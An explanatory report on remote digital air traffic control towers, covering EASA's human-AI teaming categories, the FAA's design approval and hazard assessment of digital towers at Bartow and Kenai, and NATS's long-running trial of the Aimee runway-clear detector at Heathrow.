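# Human-AI teaming and multimodal machine learning in remote digital towers: trust, explanation and safety assurance

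## What a remote digital tower is and what its controllers and software do

A remote digital tower is a facility from which controllers serve an airport through camera images and other sensor data instead of a direct view from a window. Cameras on a mast film the runway, the taxiways and the sky around the field. A network carries the pictures to a control room, which may stand beside the airport or hundreds of kilometres from it. A controller here means a licensed air traffic controller, ATCO in many documents: the person who tells pilots when they may taxi, take off and land. The industry's handbook on the subject, CANSO's *Guidance Material for Remote and Digital Towers* (2023), holds the remote service to the same international standards as the service from a conventional tower. (CANSO is the trade association of air navigation service providers, the bodies that employ most controllers.)

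### One departure and one arrival

Suppose one turboprop is waiting to leave a small single-runway airport while another is on its way in. The controller faces a bank of screens that shows the whole horizon at once. According to CANSO, many current installations fit the full 360 degrees onto 180 or 220 degrees of display, so the picture looks squeezed sideways and its two outer edges both show what lies behind the camera mast. A controller who knows the airport from its old tower has to relearn where things appear.

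The controller first sees the departing flight as a flight progress strip, which is generated from the flight plan and shows the callsign, aircraft type and destination. Strips used to be paper and are now often lines on a screen. The pilot radios for permission to start. The controller reads out the route clearance, listens as the pilot repeats it, and corrects any mistakes. Before letting the aircraft move, the controller looks over the apron in the panorama and uses a pan-tilt-zoom camera, which replaces binoculars, to check whether a fuel truck is in the way. The truck has gone, so the controller tells the pilot to taxi to the holding point, a painted line short of the runway, and marks the strip.

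By now the arriving pilot has called from eight miles out. If the airport has radar coverage, which some small ones lack, a second screen shows the aircraft as a symbol with its callsign, height and speed. At two miles a minute, it will land in four minutes. Standard procedure normally lets it cross the start of the runway only after the departing aircraft has passed the far end or begun to turn away, so the controller has to judge whether the gap is wide enough. It probably is, if the departing crew are ready. The controller asks whether they are, scans the runway from end to end, reads the wind off the weather display and clears them for take-off. Once they are airborne and out of the way, the controller scans the runway again and clears the arriving aircraft to land. If the departing crew had been slow, the controller would have had to either keep them at the line or send the arriving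 aircraft around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away for another attempt.

Traffic without a strip is often harder to handle. CANSO singles out light aircraft flying under visual flight rules, which are small, hard to spot and prone to unpredictable manoeuvres, in a digital tower as much as in a conventional one. Microphones on the airfield can help the controller locate them. A maintenance van may also stray over the holding line and cause a runway incursion, the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway's protected area. At such moments the controller compares sources that should agree (the picture, the radar, the strip and radio calls) and notices that one does not. Most of the machine-learning tools that developers propose for towers take over part of that comparison.

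Controllers in a remote tower can't step to another window to see past an obstruction, so they depend on engineers having put a camera in the right place. They also find it harder to share a screen with colleagues than to share a view through a window. But an extra camera can cover a blind spot created by a new hangar, a thermal camera helps at night, and investigators can replay the recording after an incident.

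### Single, multiple and contingency towers

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts the EU's aviation safety rules, distinguishes single mode, in which a digital tower serves one airport, from multiple mode, in which it serves two or more simultaneously. CANSO calls an operation multiple mode whenever any individual controller handles more than one airport at the same time, so a remote tower centre with four rooms, each staffed for one airport, is still working in single mode. A contingency tower takes over when a fire, a technical failure or building work closes the permanent tower. CANSO treats it as a special use of single mode and reports that the contingency towers now in operation handle the same traffic levels as conventional ones.

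Much of the interest in remote towers is financial. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Delivering air traffic services remotely*, from the European partnership for air traffic research, gives the example of a controller at an airport with a few flights a day, whom the provider must pay for mostly idle hours. A remote centre lets several airports share staff and equipment. The international controllers' federation, IFATCA (2024), reads SESAR's own research as finding single mode unattractive on cost, which leaves the larger savings to multiple mode, where one controller handles several airports at once. The eATM Portal, which sets out Europe's air traffic management plan, expects multiple mode to need up to 25% fewer controllers than single mode, though this is a planning figure and not a measured result. The expected reduction probably helps explain the disagreement over multiple mode. IFATCA has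 opposed it since 2014, while EASA holds that there is now enough information to support its safe introduction, though the concept is less mature than single mode. Single mode is better established, and IFATCA (2025) points out that the procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization refer providers to EASA's *Guidance Material on remote aerodrome air traffic services* (2023) for that mode.

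Providers in Japan have given pilots flight information remotely since 1974, but the first digital tower with a full air traffic service was approved in Sweden in April 2015, according to CANSO. Controllers at a centre in Sundsvall took charge of air traffic at Örnsköldsvik, a small airport farther up the coast. (The SESAR Joint Undertaking says the centre went live in 2014, perhaps counting from an earlier stage.) An American trial began at Leesburg, Virginia, in the summer of 2015, and a second Swedish centre followed at Stockholm in 2019. In 2021 London City, which had handled some 84,000 aircraft movements in 2019, became the first international airport to depend entirely on a remote digital tower. In Norway, the state airport operator, Avinor, opened a centre at Bodø in October 2020 to serve 15 mostly quiet airports, beginning with Vardø, about 750 kilometres away. Two years later it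 had connected eight of them, roughly a year behind plan.

### Software that shows and software that infers

The core of a digital tower is a chain of cameras, network and screens, together with the radio, lighting controls and weather data that any tower needs. None of these requires machine learning. CANSO lists object detection and automatic following among the optional enhancements, and in 2023 it still described some enhanced features as at an early stage, with their benefit and technical requirements unspecified.

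Much of the software only presents information. It stitches the images from neighbouring cameras into one panorama, magnifies part of it, or brightens it at dusk. It can also label aircraft, using radar for the position, a calibration table to convert that position into a place on the screen, and the flight plan for the callsign. If a label is wrong, for example because someone has knocked a camera out of alignment, an engineer can trace the fault through steps that people wrote down.

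Developers create learned functions by giving a model many examples and running a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit them. A detector marks objects in an image with boxes, each with a label and a score ("vehicle", 0.83), and the designers choose the score above which a box appears or an alarm sounds. A speech recogniser converts radio audio into text, from which other software extracts the callsign and the instruction. Other models predict events, such as whether an approaching aircraft will have to go around, or propose actions, such as a different runway order. Multimodal machine learning uses two or more kinds of data, and fusion combines them, or the separate outputs drawn from them, into a single estimate or alert.

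Product descriptions do not always reveal whether a tower's software is learned or hand-written. CANSO notes that a function that keeps a box on a moving aircraft may rely on radar, the camera image or both, and image tracking can run on older hand-written methods. The difference affects the evidence needed for safety assurance. In a paper for a conference of aviation directors, EASA (2026) observes that a learned system's performance depends heavily on its training and operational data, and that engineers may be unable to describe its behaviour fully through requirements passed down from the system to its parts. If the training images included few grey aircraft on wet concrete, a learned detector may miss such aircraft, and inspecting its code will not reveal the reason.

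### Human-AI teaming and EASA's categories

In human-AI teaming, a person and an AI system share a task, with defined roles and an exchange of information. EASA classifies these systems by how much authority passes from the person to the software. Its most detailed classification in a finished text is in Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024. The six categories are listed below, with tower examples that are illustrations, not EASA rulings.

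| Category | Who does what | A tower example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Software supports the person's perception or analysis; the person decides and acts | A detector draws a box around a small aircraft in the video |
| 1B, cognitive assistance | Software helps the person choose a decision or action; the person decides and acts | Software suggests letting the departure go before the arrival; the controller gives the clearances |
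| 2A, cooperation | Software carries out tasks fixed in advance, towards the person's own goal, and the person can override it | Software recognises a spoken landing clearance and updates the strip; the controller can undo the entry |
| 2B, collaboration | Person and software pursue a shared goal and can reassign tasks as they go | Software and controller settle a runway order together, and the software takes on vehicle movements when traffic builds |
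| 3A, advanced automation with a safeguard | Software decides and acts; a person safeguards it | Software issues routine clearances at a quiet airfield; a distant supervisor can step in |
| 3B, advanced automation without supervision | Software decides and acts unsupervised | Software runs a landing site for drones with nobody on duty |

Levels 1 and 2 differ in who carries out the action. A Level 1 system, however capable, leaves every action to the controller. At Level 2 the software may select and implement actions by itself, while the controller keeps full oversight, can override it at any time and remains accountable. A speech recogniser that only displays the words is a 1A aid, but it arguably becomes a 2A system once it changes the flight strip.

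Within Level 2, EASA distinguishes cooperation (2A) from collaboration (2B) by how tasks are divided between the human and the AI system. The allocation scheme is the full set of tasks that could go to either party, and the allocation pattern is the division in force at a given moment. The scheme is fixed in both categories. Under 2A, designers also set the pattern in advance. Under 2B, the pattern can change during operations, so the two parties must communicate and keep a common picture of the situation. No task may belong to both parties at once. EASA notes that an AI system has a "situation representation", not awareness in the human sense.

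EASA has since changed its wording. In June 2026 it released a proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026), which extends the guidance to Level 3, and took comments until 12 August. EASA's September paper adds a Level 0 for software that gathers and analyses information without direct contact with an end user or any link to a decision. This might include a program that counts movements from recorded video for annual statistics. The same paper labels Level 2 "human-AI cooperation or collaboration", which the 2024 text called "human-AI teaming". According to a blogger's summary of the draft, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), "teaming" now applies only to Level 2B. If the final version keeps that change, much of what researchers currently call teaming will fall outside EASA's term. The concept papers are guidance, but EASA has also drafted detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in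 a separate rulemaking proposal that responds to the EU's AI Act.

Researchers use the term more loosely than that. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes 2B as an agent that can take the initiative and negotiate with its human colleagues. Yet the paper's tower case is an assistant that suggests a runway order for the controller to follow or reject, which looks more like 1B by EASA's test. This looseness is harmless in a research project, but it would matter in an approval, where the category affects which of EASA's objectives a developer must meet.

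A low category does not guarantee low risk. A controller who expects a box around every aircraft may scan the picture less carefully, and real harm can follow if the software then fails to box one, even though it never acts on anything itself. EASA warns that people may trust a system's outputs too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. How controllers adjust their trust has to be tested in experiments.

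### Hazards, assurance and three measures of accuracy

A hazard is a condition that could cause or contribute to an accident. In a remote tower, frozen video that still looks live is a hazard because the controller might clear an aircraft onto a runway that a van entered ten seconds ago. Safety assurance is the planned work and evidence used to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe. For components built with machine learning, EASA has added learning assurance, which covers the data, the training and the checks on the resulting model.

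Safety assurance was the biggest difficulty for the first remote towers, because hardly any standards existed. The SESAR Joint Undertaking reports that the Swedish air navigation provider LFV and the manufacturer Saab had to assess risks ranging from faulty radar data and failing screens to how controllers used the digital tools. CANSO's handbook still describes validation and safety assessment as the main route to approval, with only one technical standard specific to digital towers available in 2023.

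Engineers often organise such evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to its supporting evidence. For the frozen picture, the claim might be that a freeze will not lead a controller to use an occupied runway. That claim would depend on narrower claims that the system detects a freeze within one second, that controllers notice the warning, and that they can then stop traffic safely. Test records could support the first, but only trials with controllers could support the second, so a provider with excellent test records and no such trials would have a visible gap in its argument. Whether controllers like a tool, whether it is accurate on test data and whether it is safe in service are likewise separate questions, and evidence on one counts towards another only if someone can show how they are connected.

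A detector's accuracy is usually reported as precision, the share of alerts that are correct, and recall, the share of real events that the system detects. Suppose vehicles or animals enter a runway's protected area 50 times during a trial, and the detector raises 60 alerts, 45 for real entries and 15 for shadows or rain on the lens. Precision is 45 out of 60, or 75%, and recall is 45 out of 50, or 90%. The five missed entries should worry a safety assessor most. Lowering the score at which the alarm sounds will usually catch more of them but also cause more false alarms.

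Precision and recall measured at one airport don't transfer well to another. Suppose the same detector is moved to a quieter airport with 10 real entries, where its recall stays at 90% and the weather causes the same 15 false alarms. It raises 24 alerts, of which 9 are correct, so precision drops to 37.5% with no change in the software. Controllers there would soon learn that most alerts are false. The results also depend on what the testers count. A detector that finds a van in 90% of video frames might catch every van eventually, or might miss each one for its first few seconds on the runway.

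The usual measure of speech recognition accuracy is word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the software transcribes the ten-word clearance "Nordic four two one runway one two cleared to land" with "nine" instead of "one" in the callsign and leaves out "to", it has made two errors, a rate of 20%. The measure counts both errors equally, even though the missing "to" doesn't change the meaning and the wrong digit makes the transcript show a different aircraft being cleared to land.

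## How the first American digital towers were approved

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and also employs most of the country's controllers, issued its first design approval for a digital tower in September 2026. By November, digital towers were handling traffic at Bartow in Florida and Kenai in Alaska. The FAA wrote its requirements for cameras, networks and screens, and treated functions such as object tracking as optional. Its process is therefore a fairly clean example of how regulators and engineers assure the safety of a digital tower without machine learning.

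### The pilots at Leesburg and Fort Collins

The FAA began testing in 2007 at its technical centre in Atlantic City, according to Flying's *Coalition Pushes for Remote and Digital Air Traffic Control Towers*. Controllers there liked the view on the displays but said they would feel more comfortable with a mix of old and new equipment. State and private backers, without the FAA, later paid for projects at Leesburg Executive in Virginia and Northern Colorado Regional, which serves Fort Collins and Loveland.

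Saab's camera-based tower at Leesburg began providing air traffic control in 2018, and the FAA judged it operationally viable in 2021 (Ryan, 2026, *Digital Towers Operational at Two Airports*). That year the FAA also let it operate without a backup tower and began the process of approving its design, but Saab withdrew from that process in 2022. The FAA ended the Leesburg programme in June 2023, and the controllers moved into a mobile tower while the town set about building a permanent one.

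Sources differ on why the pilot projects were shelved. Flying quotes Saab as seeing "no reasonable path for approval", while *First Digital Towers in U.S. Now Online, More Approved* (2026), in the business aviation magazine AIN, attributes the shelving of both projects to the FAA's decision to concentrate on standards. Ryan reports that aviation organisations and elected officials opposed the decision to close Leesburg's remote tower.

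These accounts are compatible because the FAA makes two separate judgements. It bases the finding of operational viability on its *Remote Tower (RT) System Operational Visual Requirements*, a list of what controllers need to see to do their work. Design approval depends on whether the manufacturer specified, built and tested the system in a way that makes dangerous failures rare. Saab had the finding of operational viability and was seeking design approval while the rules for that approval were unfinished. In February 2022 the FAA's description of the approval process was still a draft, and it mentioned a siting order that nobody had yet written and an inspection checklist still "under development". The agenda for the FAA's *Remote Tower Industry Awareness Briefing* (2023) included version 4.0 of the technical requirements, and version 5.0 followed in June 2024. Saab would have been designing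 to requirements that were changing, which lends its complaint some weight, but this does not show whether the Leesburg system would have met the later versions.

### The mandate, Bartow and Kenai

Congress revived the effort in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, which, according to AIN, directed the FAA to establish a formal programme. By then Florida was becoming a test site. Airport Improvement's *Bartow Executive Redefines Air Traffic Control With Digital Tower* (2025) describes Bartow as a busy airport for private and business flying, with a training academy for controllers alongside the new equipment. The state provided $6.1 million for the tower, and the Austrian company Frequentis designed the system with the airport and a contractor. Airport Improvement reported in late 2025 that the plan was to begin controlling live traffic as a test in January 2026 and to move all services to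 the new system in July.

The FAA approved the design of Frequentis's smartVISION in September, and Bartow began operating the system the same month. The approval initially covers single-runway airports in Class D airspace, the controlled zone around a smaller towered airport, which generally extends from the ground to 2,500 feet above it. On 6 November the FAA announced that Bartow and Kenai were both operational. Neither Ryan nor AIN names the supplier at Kenai, so the details below about Frequentis's equipment apply to Bartow.

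Five more airports are to follow: Winter Haven and Venice in Florida, Montgomery County Airpark in Maryland, Johnston Regional in North Carolina and Durango-La Plata County in Colorado. Ryan puts the federal money for digital towers at $50 million. Venice's city council has yet to vote on accepting the grants, and a local aviation society quoted by AIN expects completion by about mid-2028. Montgomery County still needs local approval, an environmental review, new airspace and FAA commissioning of the system. The FAA may buy up to 50 systems over five years, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA seeks remote air traffic control tower tech for U.S. airports*.

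### What design approval covers and what commissioning adds

*Digital Tower (DT) Systems*, the FAA's programme web page, describes how the agency set its requirements. Staff first defined what controllers must be able to see. A panel then identified what could go wrong, assessed how serious each failure would be, and published the results in the FAA's *Remote Tower (RT) Systems Operational Safety Assessment (OSA) for Non-Federal Applications* (2021). The FAA used those hazards to derive minimum requirements for function, performance and safety, and revised the technical specification to match. The page still lists the main requirements documents as drafts, so the 2026 approval may be based on later versions. According to the page, the FAA now prefers "digital tower" to "remote tower" because the control room may be at the airport itself.

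A manufacturer seeks design approval for a product, and an airport owner then seeks commissioning for one installation of it. The FAA's *Remote Tower (RT) Systems for Non-Federal Applications* (2022), a draft advisory circular, describes both. ("Non-federal" means that the airport or another local body owns and maintains the equipment.)

Design approval starts with an intake check. The manufacturer hands over a specification, an account of how controllers would use the system, a first hazard assessment and some evidence that the idea is workable. A series of reviews follows:

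1. In the planning review, the FAA checks that the manufacturer's development process could reasonably be expected to produce a compliant system.
2. In the requirements review, the manufacturer traces every FAA requirement into its own specification, or asks for a waiver or deviation.
3. In the architecture review, it assigns each requirement to a particular piece of hardware, software or procedure.
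4. In the verification review, it supplies test results to show that each piece does what its requirements demand.

Software and complex electronics get additional reviews against the industry standards DO-278A and DO-254. The manufacturer also has to write manuals, training material, a security plan and a plan for choosing camera positions.

After the paperwork, the FAA evaluates a real installation. Its staff run the system continuously for a long period, such as 30 days, and audit whether the equipment matches the approved drawings. Controllers then test it in phases. In the passive phase, a conventional or mobile tower handles the traffic while controllers in the new room watch the same aircraft and judge whether they could have controlled them from there. In the active phase, they control live traffic. If the system passes, the FAA sends the manufacturer a letter stating any operational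 limits and adds that exact configuration to its list of qualified systems.

Commissioning covers everything that depends on the site. The airport owner draws up a plan of where cameras, microphones and screens will go, and marks which parts of the panorama show the runway and other areas controllers are responsible for. A failure in those parts counts as critical, unlike one in a view of the car park. The owner must also identify the hardest cases at that airport, such as the smallest object at the greatest distance. The system then goes through calibration, acceptance tests, a shorter evaluation by air traffic staff, and an inspection. The owner signs an operations and maintenance manual with the FAA and, where the air traffic manager thinks it necessary, a letter of agreement that can include the procedure to follow if the picture is lost. FAA inspectors typically return once a year, and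 an airport that falls out of compliance can lose its commissioning.

The division is sensible because a camera that passed every laboratory test can still be installed where a hangar blocks its view. A design approval alone is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will work at a particular airport.

### Requirements for the picture

The most detailed public figures are in draft version 5.0 of the FAA's *Remote Tower (RT) Systems Minimum Functional and Performance Requirements for Non-federal Applications* (2024).

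| Subject | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Coverage | A continuous 360-degree view from one fixed point, using visible-light cameras only |
| Image rate | 25 images a second |
| Delay | No more than 1 second between an event and its appearance on screen |
| Agreement between cameras | Combined images come from the same moment, within one frame |
| Alarm | A visible and audible warning within 1 second of the picture becoming dangerously misleading |
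| Undetected misleading picture | Probability of at most 3 in 100,000 in any 120 seconds |
| Loss of the picture | Probability of at most 1.5 in 100,000 per 120 seconds |
| Switch to spare equipment | 3 seconds if automatic, 30 seconds if manual |
| Repair | 2 hours on average, with technicians and parts at hand |

Controllers also need magnification, either from a zoom camera or from short-focus binoculars pointed at the video wall.

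The manufacturer, not the FAA, sets the distances used to judge image quality. It declares how far away a controller can detect a vehicle, recognise it as a vehicle, or tell one type of small aircraft from another, and those distances limit which airports can use the system. To check a claim, testers place nine targets in front of the camera, one at a time in random order, and an observer at the screen has to get all nine right. In the vehicle test some of the targets are blank, so an observer who guessed would pass about once in 500 attempts. But nine trials are too few to separate a good system from a very good one, because an observer who was right 90% of the time would still pass nearly four times in ten.

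The suggested targets are black silhouettes on a white background, and the test is designed for bright daylight, no cloud and at least 10 kilometres of visibility. Real aircraft in poor light are much harder to see. The FAA's later trials with controllers and live traffic may reveal such problems, but only in the weather that occurs during those trials.

The test for delay is simpler and looks hard to cheat. Testers synchronise two clocks, hold one in front of the airport camera and place the other beside the screen, then photograph the screen and the second clock together. The difference between the two times shown is the delay. Testers sample one frame in a hundred for at least five minutes, with the network at its heaviest expected load and every optional feature switched on. The longest delay must be within one second.

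The table's limit for a lost picture is equivalent to about one loss every 2,200 hours of continuous operation, or about three months. If each repair took two hours, the picture would be available 99.9% of the time, and the FAA warns airport owners in its circular that this may not be enough everywhere. The limit for an undetected misleading picture is equivalent to about one every 1,100 hours, so the draft allows the more dangerous failure twice as often. In its 2021 assessment, the FAA recommended a limit on misleading pictures that was about fifteen times stricter, one in a million per 60 seconds. The two limits are only roughly comparable, because the 2021 figure counted any picture more than a second late, while the draft counts only failures that contribute to a major hazard. Both are design limits and do not show how often Bartow's picture actually fails.

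Europe has a technical standard for the same chain of equipment, *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standard for Remote Tower Optical Systems* (ED-240B), published in 2023 by EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation electronics. It specifies performance "glass-to-glass", from the camera lens to the display. The FAA's 2021 assessment cites the 2018 edition for the one-second delay, and the circular uses that edition's format for recording the hardest detection cases. The main difference in scope is that EUROCAE's standard also covers optional functions, including motion indications based on visual tracking, cameras that follow an object automatically, and sensors other than cameras. The FAA leaves the design of such functions to manufacturers and refers them to the ED-240 series for guidance.

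The FAA's drafts apply only to one control room serving one airport with one runway, and they do not address radar integration. EASA's guidance on remote aerodrome services also covers multiple mode.

### When the picture freezes

If the picture freezes after a controller has cleared a turboprop for take-off while another aircraft is on final approach, the screen may still show the turboprop at the holding point when it has already rolled onto the runway. The FAA's panel used almost exactly this case and concluded that, by the time the controller noticed and cancelled the take-off, the result could be a Category B runway incursion, which has a significant potential for collision.

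The first defence is for the system to monitor itself. Within a second of the picture becoming misleading, it must sound an alarm and display a "degraded" status on the panorama. The manufacturer can choose the method, such as comparing the time stamps of successive frames. Testers inject a fault for each monitor and time the alarm, but this tests the monitors only against faults that someone anticipated.

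If the alarm fails, the controller has to notice that the picture has frozen. The panel expected controllers to notice fairly quickly, because engine noise or a pilot's radio call would contradict the picture, or an aircraft would fail to cross from one screen to the next. Members thought a freeze would be harder to spot in low light and easier to spot at a busy airport, where something is nearly always moving. Remote towers, however, make the most financial sense at quiet airports. All but one member rated the hazard "major".

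A delayed picture is harder to notice. If one screen lags behind its neighbour, the same aircraft may appear on both, which reveals the fault. If every screen lags equally, the scene looks normal even though it is out of date. An arriving aircraft flying at two miles a minute covers about 60 metres during a one-second delay, which is tolerable, but 600 metres during a ten-second delay. The panel rated this hazard major without dissent. Members also worried that pilots would trust the tower's instructions until the last moment.

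Once the controller knows the view is lost, they rely mainly on the radio. Proposed actions included cancelling landing clearances, announcing the loss on the frequency, stopping traffic on the ground, and working from a written list of callsigns and aircraft types. Spare equipment may restore the picture within seconds. If it doesn't, and the local plan offers no other remedy, the tower goes to "ATC Zero", the FAA's term for a facility that can no longer provide its service. Pilots then follow the procedures for airports without a tower. The panel estimated that this transition would take 60 to 120 seconds. An aircraft on approach would cover two to four miles in that time, so one already close to the runway would have to land or go around before the transition was complete.

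The panel first voted seven to two to rate a total loss of the picture as "minor". It then voted five to four for "major", after the unions for controllers and technicians had argued their case at a further meeting. Those who favoured "minor" pointed out that pilots in this kind of airspace are responsible for seeing and avoiding one another, and that the controller could still talk to them. Their opponents replied that a controller in a conventional tower never loses the entire view in an instant, and that the proposed emergency procedures were not proven safeguards because nobody had tested them. The second argument seems stronger, because a safety assessment shouldn't take credit for an untested procedure, even one that may well work.

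The Leesburg trials indicated that service could continue for up to four hours after the loss of a non-critical part of the view, and indefinitely without the airfield microphones. Partly for that reason, the panel rated the loss of airfield sound as "minimal". That rating is reasonable if only the sound is lost, but sound also helps controllers notice a frozen picture, and the same network may carry both. If that network fails, the controller can lose both the picture and one of the means of checking it. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several supposedly separate protections. The FAA requires the airfield sound system to be independent of the controllers' radio, so a pilot's voice is a more dependable check than airfield sound.

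The panel considered only hypothetical cases and used expert judgement to estimate how soon controllers would notice a fault. Investigators' findings from real outages, or simulator trials with unannounced freezes, would be a better basis for those estimates.

### The boxes at Bartow

Bartow's screens show boxes around aircraft and projected approach slopes as well as video, and the tower also has thermal cameras, according to Airport Improvement. It is unclear from public descriptions of the system whether a machine-learning detector draws the boxes or whether the design approval covers them.

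The FAA's 2024 draft treats boxes around aircraft and thermal images as supplementary. They must meet the same limits on image rate and delay as the main picture and must not get in the controller's way, and the controller should be able to clear them with a single input. The draft sets no minimum recall or precision for a function that boxes aircraft. The manufacturer uses its own safety process to determine the level of software assurance needed, and the FAA examines the added functions during the requirements review. Frequentis may have done this thoroughly, but readers cannot tell from the published requirements how often the system must box an aircraft that is in view.

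The approval is good evidence that the FAA was satisfied with the camera chain, its alarms and its fallback arrangements, and that the agency's air traffic staff found the system usable at a single-runway airport. It provides no public evidence that a learned detector is accurate, or that controllers keep scanning the runway properly when software draws boxes around objects for them.

A learned detector would also fit the process poorly. The FAA's reviews depend on passing requirements down from the system to each part, and EASA has pointed out that this method has limits for learned software. Europe's proposed AI rules would therefore set requirements for training data, but these American drafts have no equivalent. The FAA's control over changes would still apply. The draft circular requires a manufacturer to submit an analysis of any software change and get FAA approval before installing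 the new version in a commissioned tower. A supplier that retrained its detector every winter on new footage of snow would need approval each time.

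## Heathrow's camera system for telling when a runway is clear

Controllers at London Heathrow work from a conventional tower, but since 2019 their employer, NATS, has been testing Aimee, machine-learning software from the Canadian company Searidge Technologies. Aimee uses camera images of the runway exits to detect when a landing aircraft has left the runway, so that the next one can land. NATS has announced how many arrivals the software monitored but not how many it got wrong.

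### Why low cloud costs landings

Heathrow's tower is 87 metres tall. According to NATS's *Challenging our digital tower assumptions* (2019), it disappears into low cloud on 15 to 20 days a year while it is clear at ground level. The controllers then depend on radar to tell whether an arrival has left the runway, and they allow extra time between landings to be safe. NATS says this reduces the landing rate by 20%. At an illustrative 40 landings an hour, a 20% cut leaves 32, which increases the average time between landings from 90 seconds to about 112.

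Pilots landing in fog follow the radio beams of the instrument landing system, which an aircraft on the runway can interrupt (NATS, 2022). Controllers widen the spacing between aircraft to protect the signal, and they would still need to do so if they had a better view of the runway. In a briefing, NATS (2015) told airline crews not to expect a protected beam when the runway visual range (how far a pilot can see along the runway) is 600 metres or more, however low the cloud. On low-cloud days with that much visibility, the extra spacing exists mainly because the controllers can't see the runway, and this is the spacing NATS first hoped to recover.

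### From video to alert

The cameras near the ground matter most. Vision Systems Design's *Trials conducted in UK on AI platform designed to assist* (2019) says that NATS placed 20 cameras low enough to stay below the cloud. Another 18 are on the tower, where cloud may block their view as well as the controllers'.

Aimee combines the video with radar, a simple case of fusion. According to Marco Rueckert, Searidge's head of innovation, the system takes an aircraft's initial position from radar, which updates once a second, and corrects it with video at 25 frames a second (Wolfe, 2020, *How Searidge Uses Artificial Intelligence to Revolutionize Airports, Air Traffic Management*). An aircraft turning off the runway at 15 metres a second moves 15 metres between radar updates but only 60 centimetres between frames, so video can time its exit much more precisely.

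A neural network then performs image segmentation, identifying the pixels that belong to an aircraft and so tracing its outline. Searidge trained the network on archived footage from the airfield. The outline matters because the system has to recognise when all the aircraft's extremities have left the runway, as Rueckert explains in *The Art of Intelligence in Digital Towers*. If the nose of a 75-metre airliner moving at 15 metres a second triggered the alert, the alert would come five seconds before the tail was clear.

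The controller sees a label on each aircraft and receives an alert once the aircraft has passed the edge of the runway safety strip, the protected ground beside the runway. NATS leaves the controller to decide whether to clear the following aircraft to land. Pilots hear the same words on the radio whether or not Aimee is in use. The system looks like 1A under EASA's test, because it only supports the controller's perception.

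When the tower is in cloud, the controller can't look out of the window to check an alert and can only check it against the camera picture or the radar display. Looking at either uses some of the 22 seconds the system is meant to save. The controller still makes the decision, but relies on the system for much of the evidence.

### The trial

NATS began the trial in January 2019. During the trial, controllers did not use the alerts to manage real landings. NATS planned to run Aimee on more than 50,000 arrivals by March, then present the findings to the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), and possibly start using the system that year.

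In March 2020, Avionics International's *NATS Continues Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Low Visibility Procedures at Heathrow* (2020) reported that NATS had analysed more than 40,000 arrivals on the northern runway and intended to submit its safety analysis to the CAA later that year. Andy Taylor, who led the work at NATS, called the results "good". In June, Searidge reported 50,000 aircraft movements over three months, a total that may not be comparable because "movements" normally includes departures. Neither account gives the number of false or missing alerts, their timing, or the weather in which they occurred, so Taylor's assessment is only a developer's opinion of its own trial. NATS (2025) describes Searidge as a wholly owned subsidiary, so the two companies can't now serve as independent checks on each other.

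The trial also seems to have covered only part of the runway system. In the blog post *Artificial intelligence counters tower*, pvandervorts (2019) says that the test used two cameras on a mast between two exits, while Heathrow has 34 entry and exit points. A personal blog is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Wolfe's report that in June 2020 Searidge was still looking for a business case to equip every exit.

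The promised 20% gain is a projection. It assumes that the alerts would restore all the landings lost to cloud, which a non-operational trial could not test. In December 2019 NATS announced it would extend the trial to full low-visibility conditions. Taylor hoped eventually to use the system at a runway visual range of 75 metres, where fog would affect the cameras as well as the controllers.

### What has happened since

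In October 2023 Rueckert still described the Heathrow system as "being trialled", and noted that the regulator must approve any such system before it goes into operation. In November 2024 Euronews (2024) put the number of flights tested at over 40,000, the same figure as in 2020. In 2025 Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* described Aimee as under test at Heathrow and at Singapore's Changi airport. None of these accounts reports that the CAA has approved the runway-clear alerts or that NATS has abandoned them, so they support describing the system only as a long-running trial.

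Heathrow has meanwhile shifted its plans for digital equipment towards a contingency tower. NATS (2023) planned to open a new backup control room in 2025 and add live camera images in a second phase. NATS (2025) reported that a fully digital version was in detailed final design, and Euronews reported a target of 2027 for operation. The cameras could provide another way to bring Aimee into service, but a contingency tower can operate without runway-clear alerts.

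CAAS, Singapore's aviation authority, engaged NATS in 2017 to develop a prototype digital tower, and Mark, in *Flying*, suggested that Changi could become the first airport to use the new technology live. In July 2026, CAAS said that work on an Integrated Digital Tower System would start in August, with first operation in 2030 and completion in the mid-2030s (CAAS, 2026). In that announcement, CAAS did not name a supplier or mention a function for telling when a runway is clear.

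Searidge has had more success with other uses of the platform. According to TechTouchAsia's *NVIDIA powers air traffic control and safety solutions from Searidge Technologies* (2022), a vendor's post copied to a blog, Aimee automates traffic lights at Hong Kong where service roads cross taxiways. At Manchester, NATS planned to install apron cameras in 2026 and mentioned Aimee only as a possible addition. NATS and the Spanish technology company Indra Group have since agreed to form a joint venture, Iqonair, that will include Searidge's AI tools, subject to regulatory approval. None of this is evidence that the runway-clear alert is safe, because a traffic light on a service road involves different hazards.

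### Two kinds of error

Suppose Aimee reports the runway clear while an airliner's tail is still over it. If the airliner keeps rolling, it will be gone within seconds, the next aircraft will land on an empty runway, and nobody may notice the mistake. The mistake is dangerous if the airliner has stopped, perhaps because another aircraft is blocking the taxiway ahead. The controller then clears the next arrival to land when it is two miles, or about a minute, from an occupied runway.

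Other barriers could still prevent a collision. The controller may notice on the video or radar that the airliner hasn't moved, or its crew may report that they are stuck. A safety net using surface radar could also sound a warning. The landing crew may also see the airliner after they come out of the cloud. With the cloud base at 200 feet and a normal three-degree approach, they would have a little under 20 seconds before touchdown to see it and go around. In dense fog they might not see it at all.

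These barriers are not fully separate. FlightGlobal describes low-visibility procedures at Heathrow that use radar and multilateration, which locates an aircraft by timing its transponder signals at several receivers. Neither depends on light, so they could be a strong check on a camera. But Aimee takes its initial position from radar, so a wrong radar track could create a common-cause failure by misleading both the alert and the display that the controller uses to check it.

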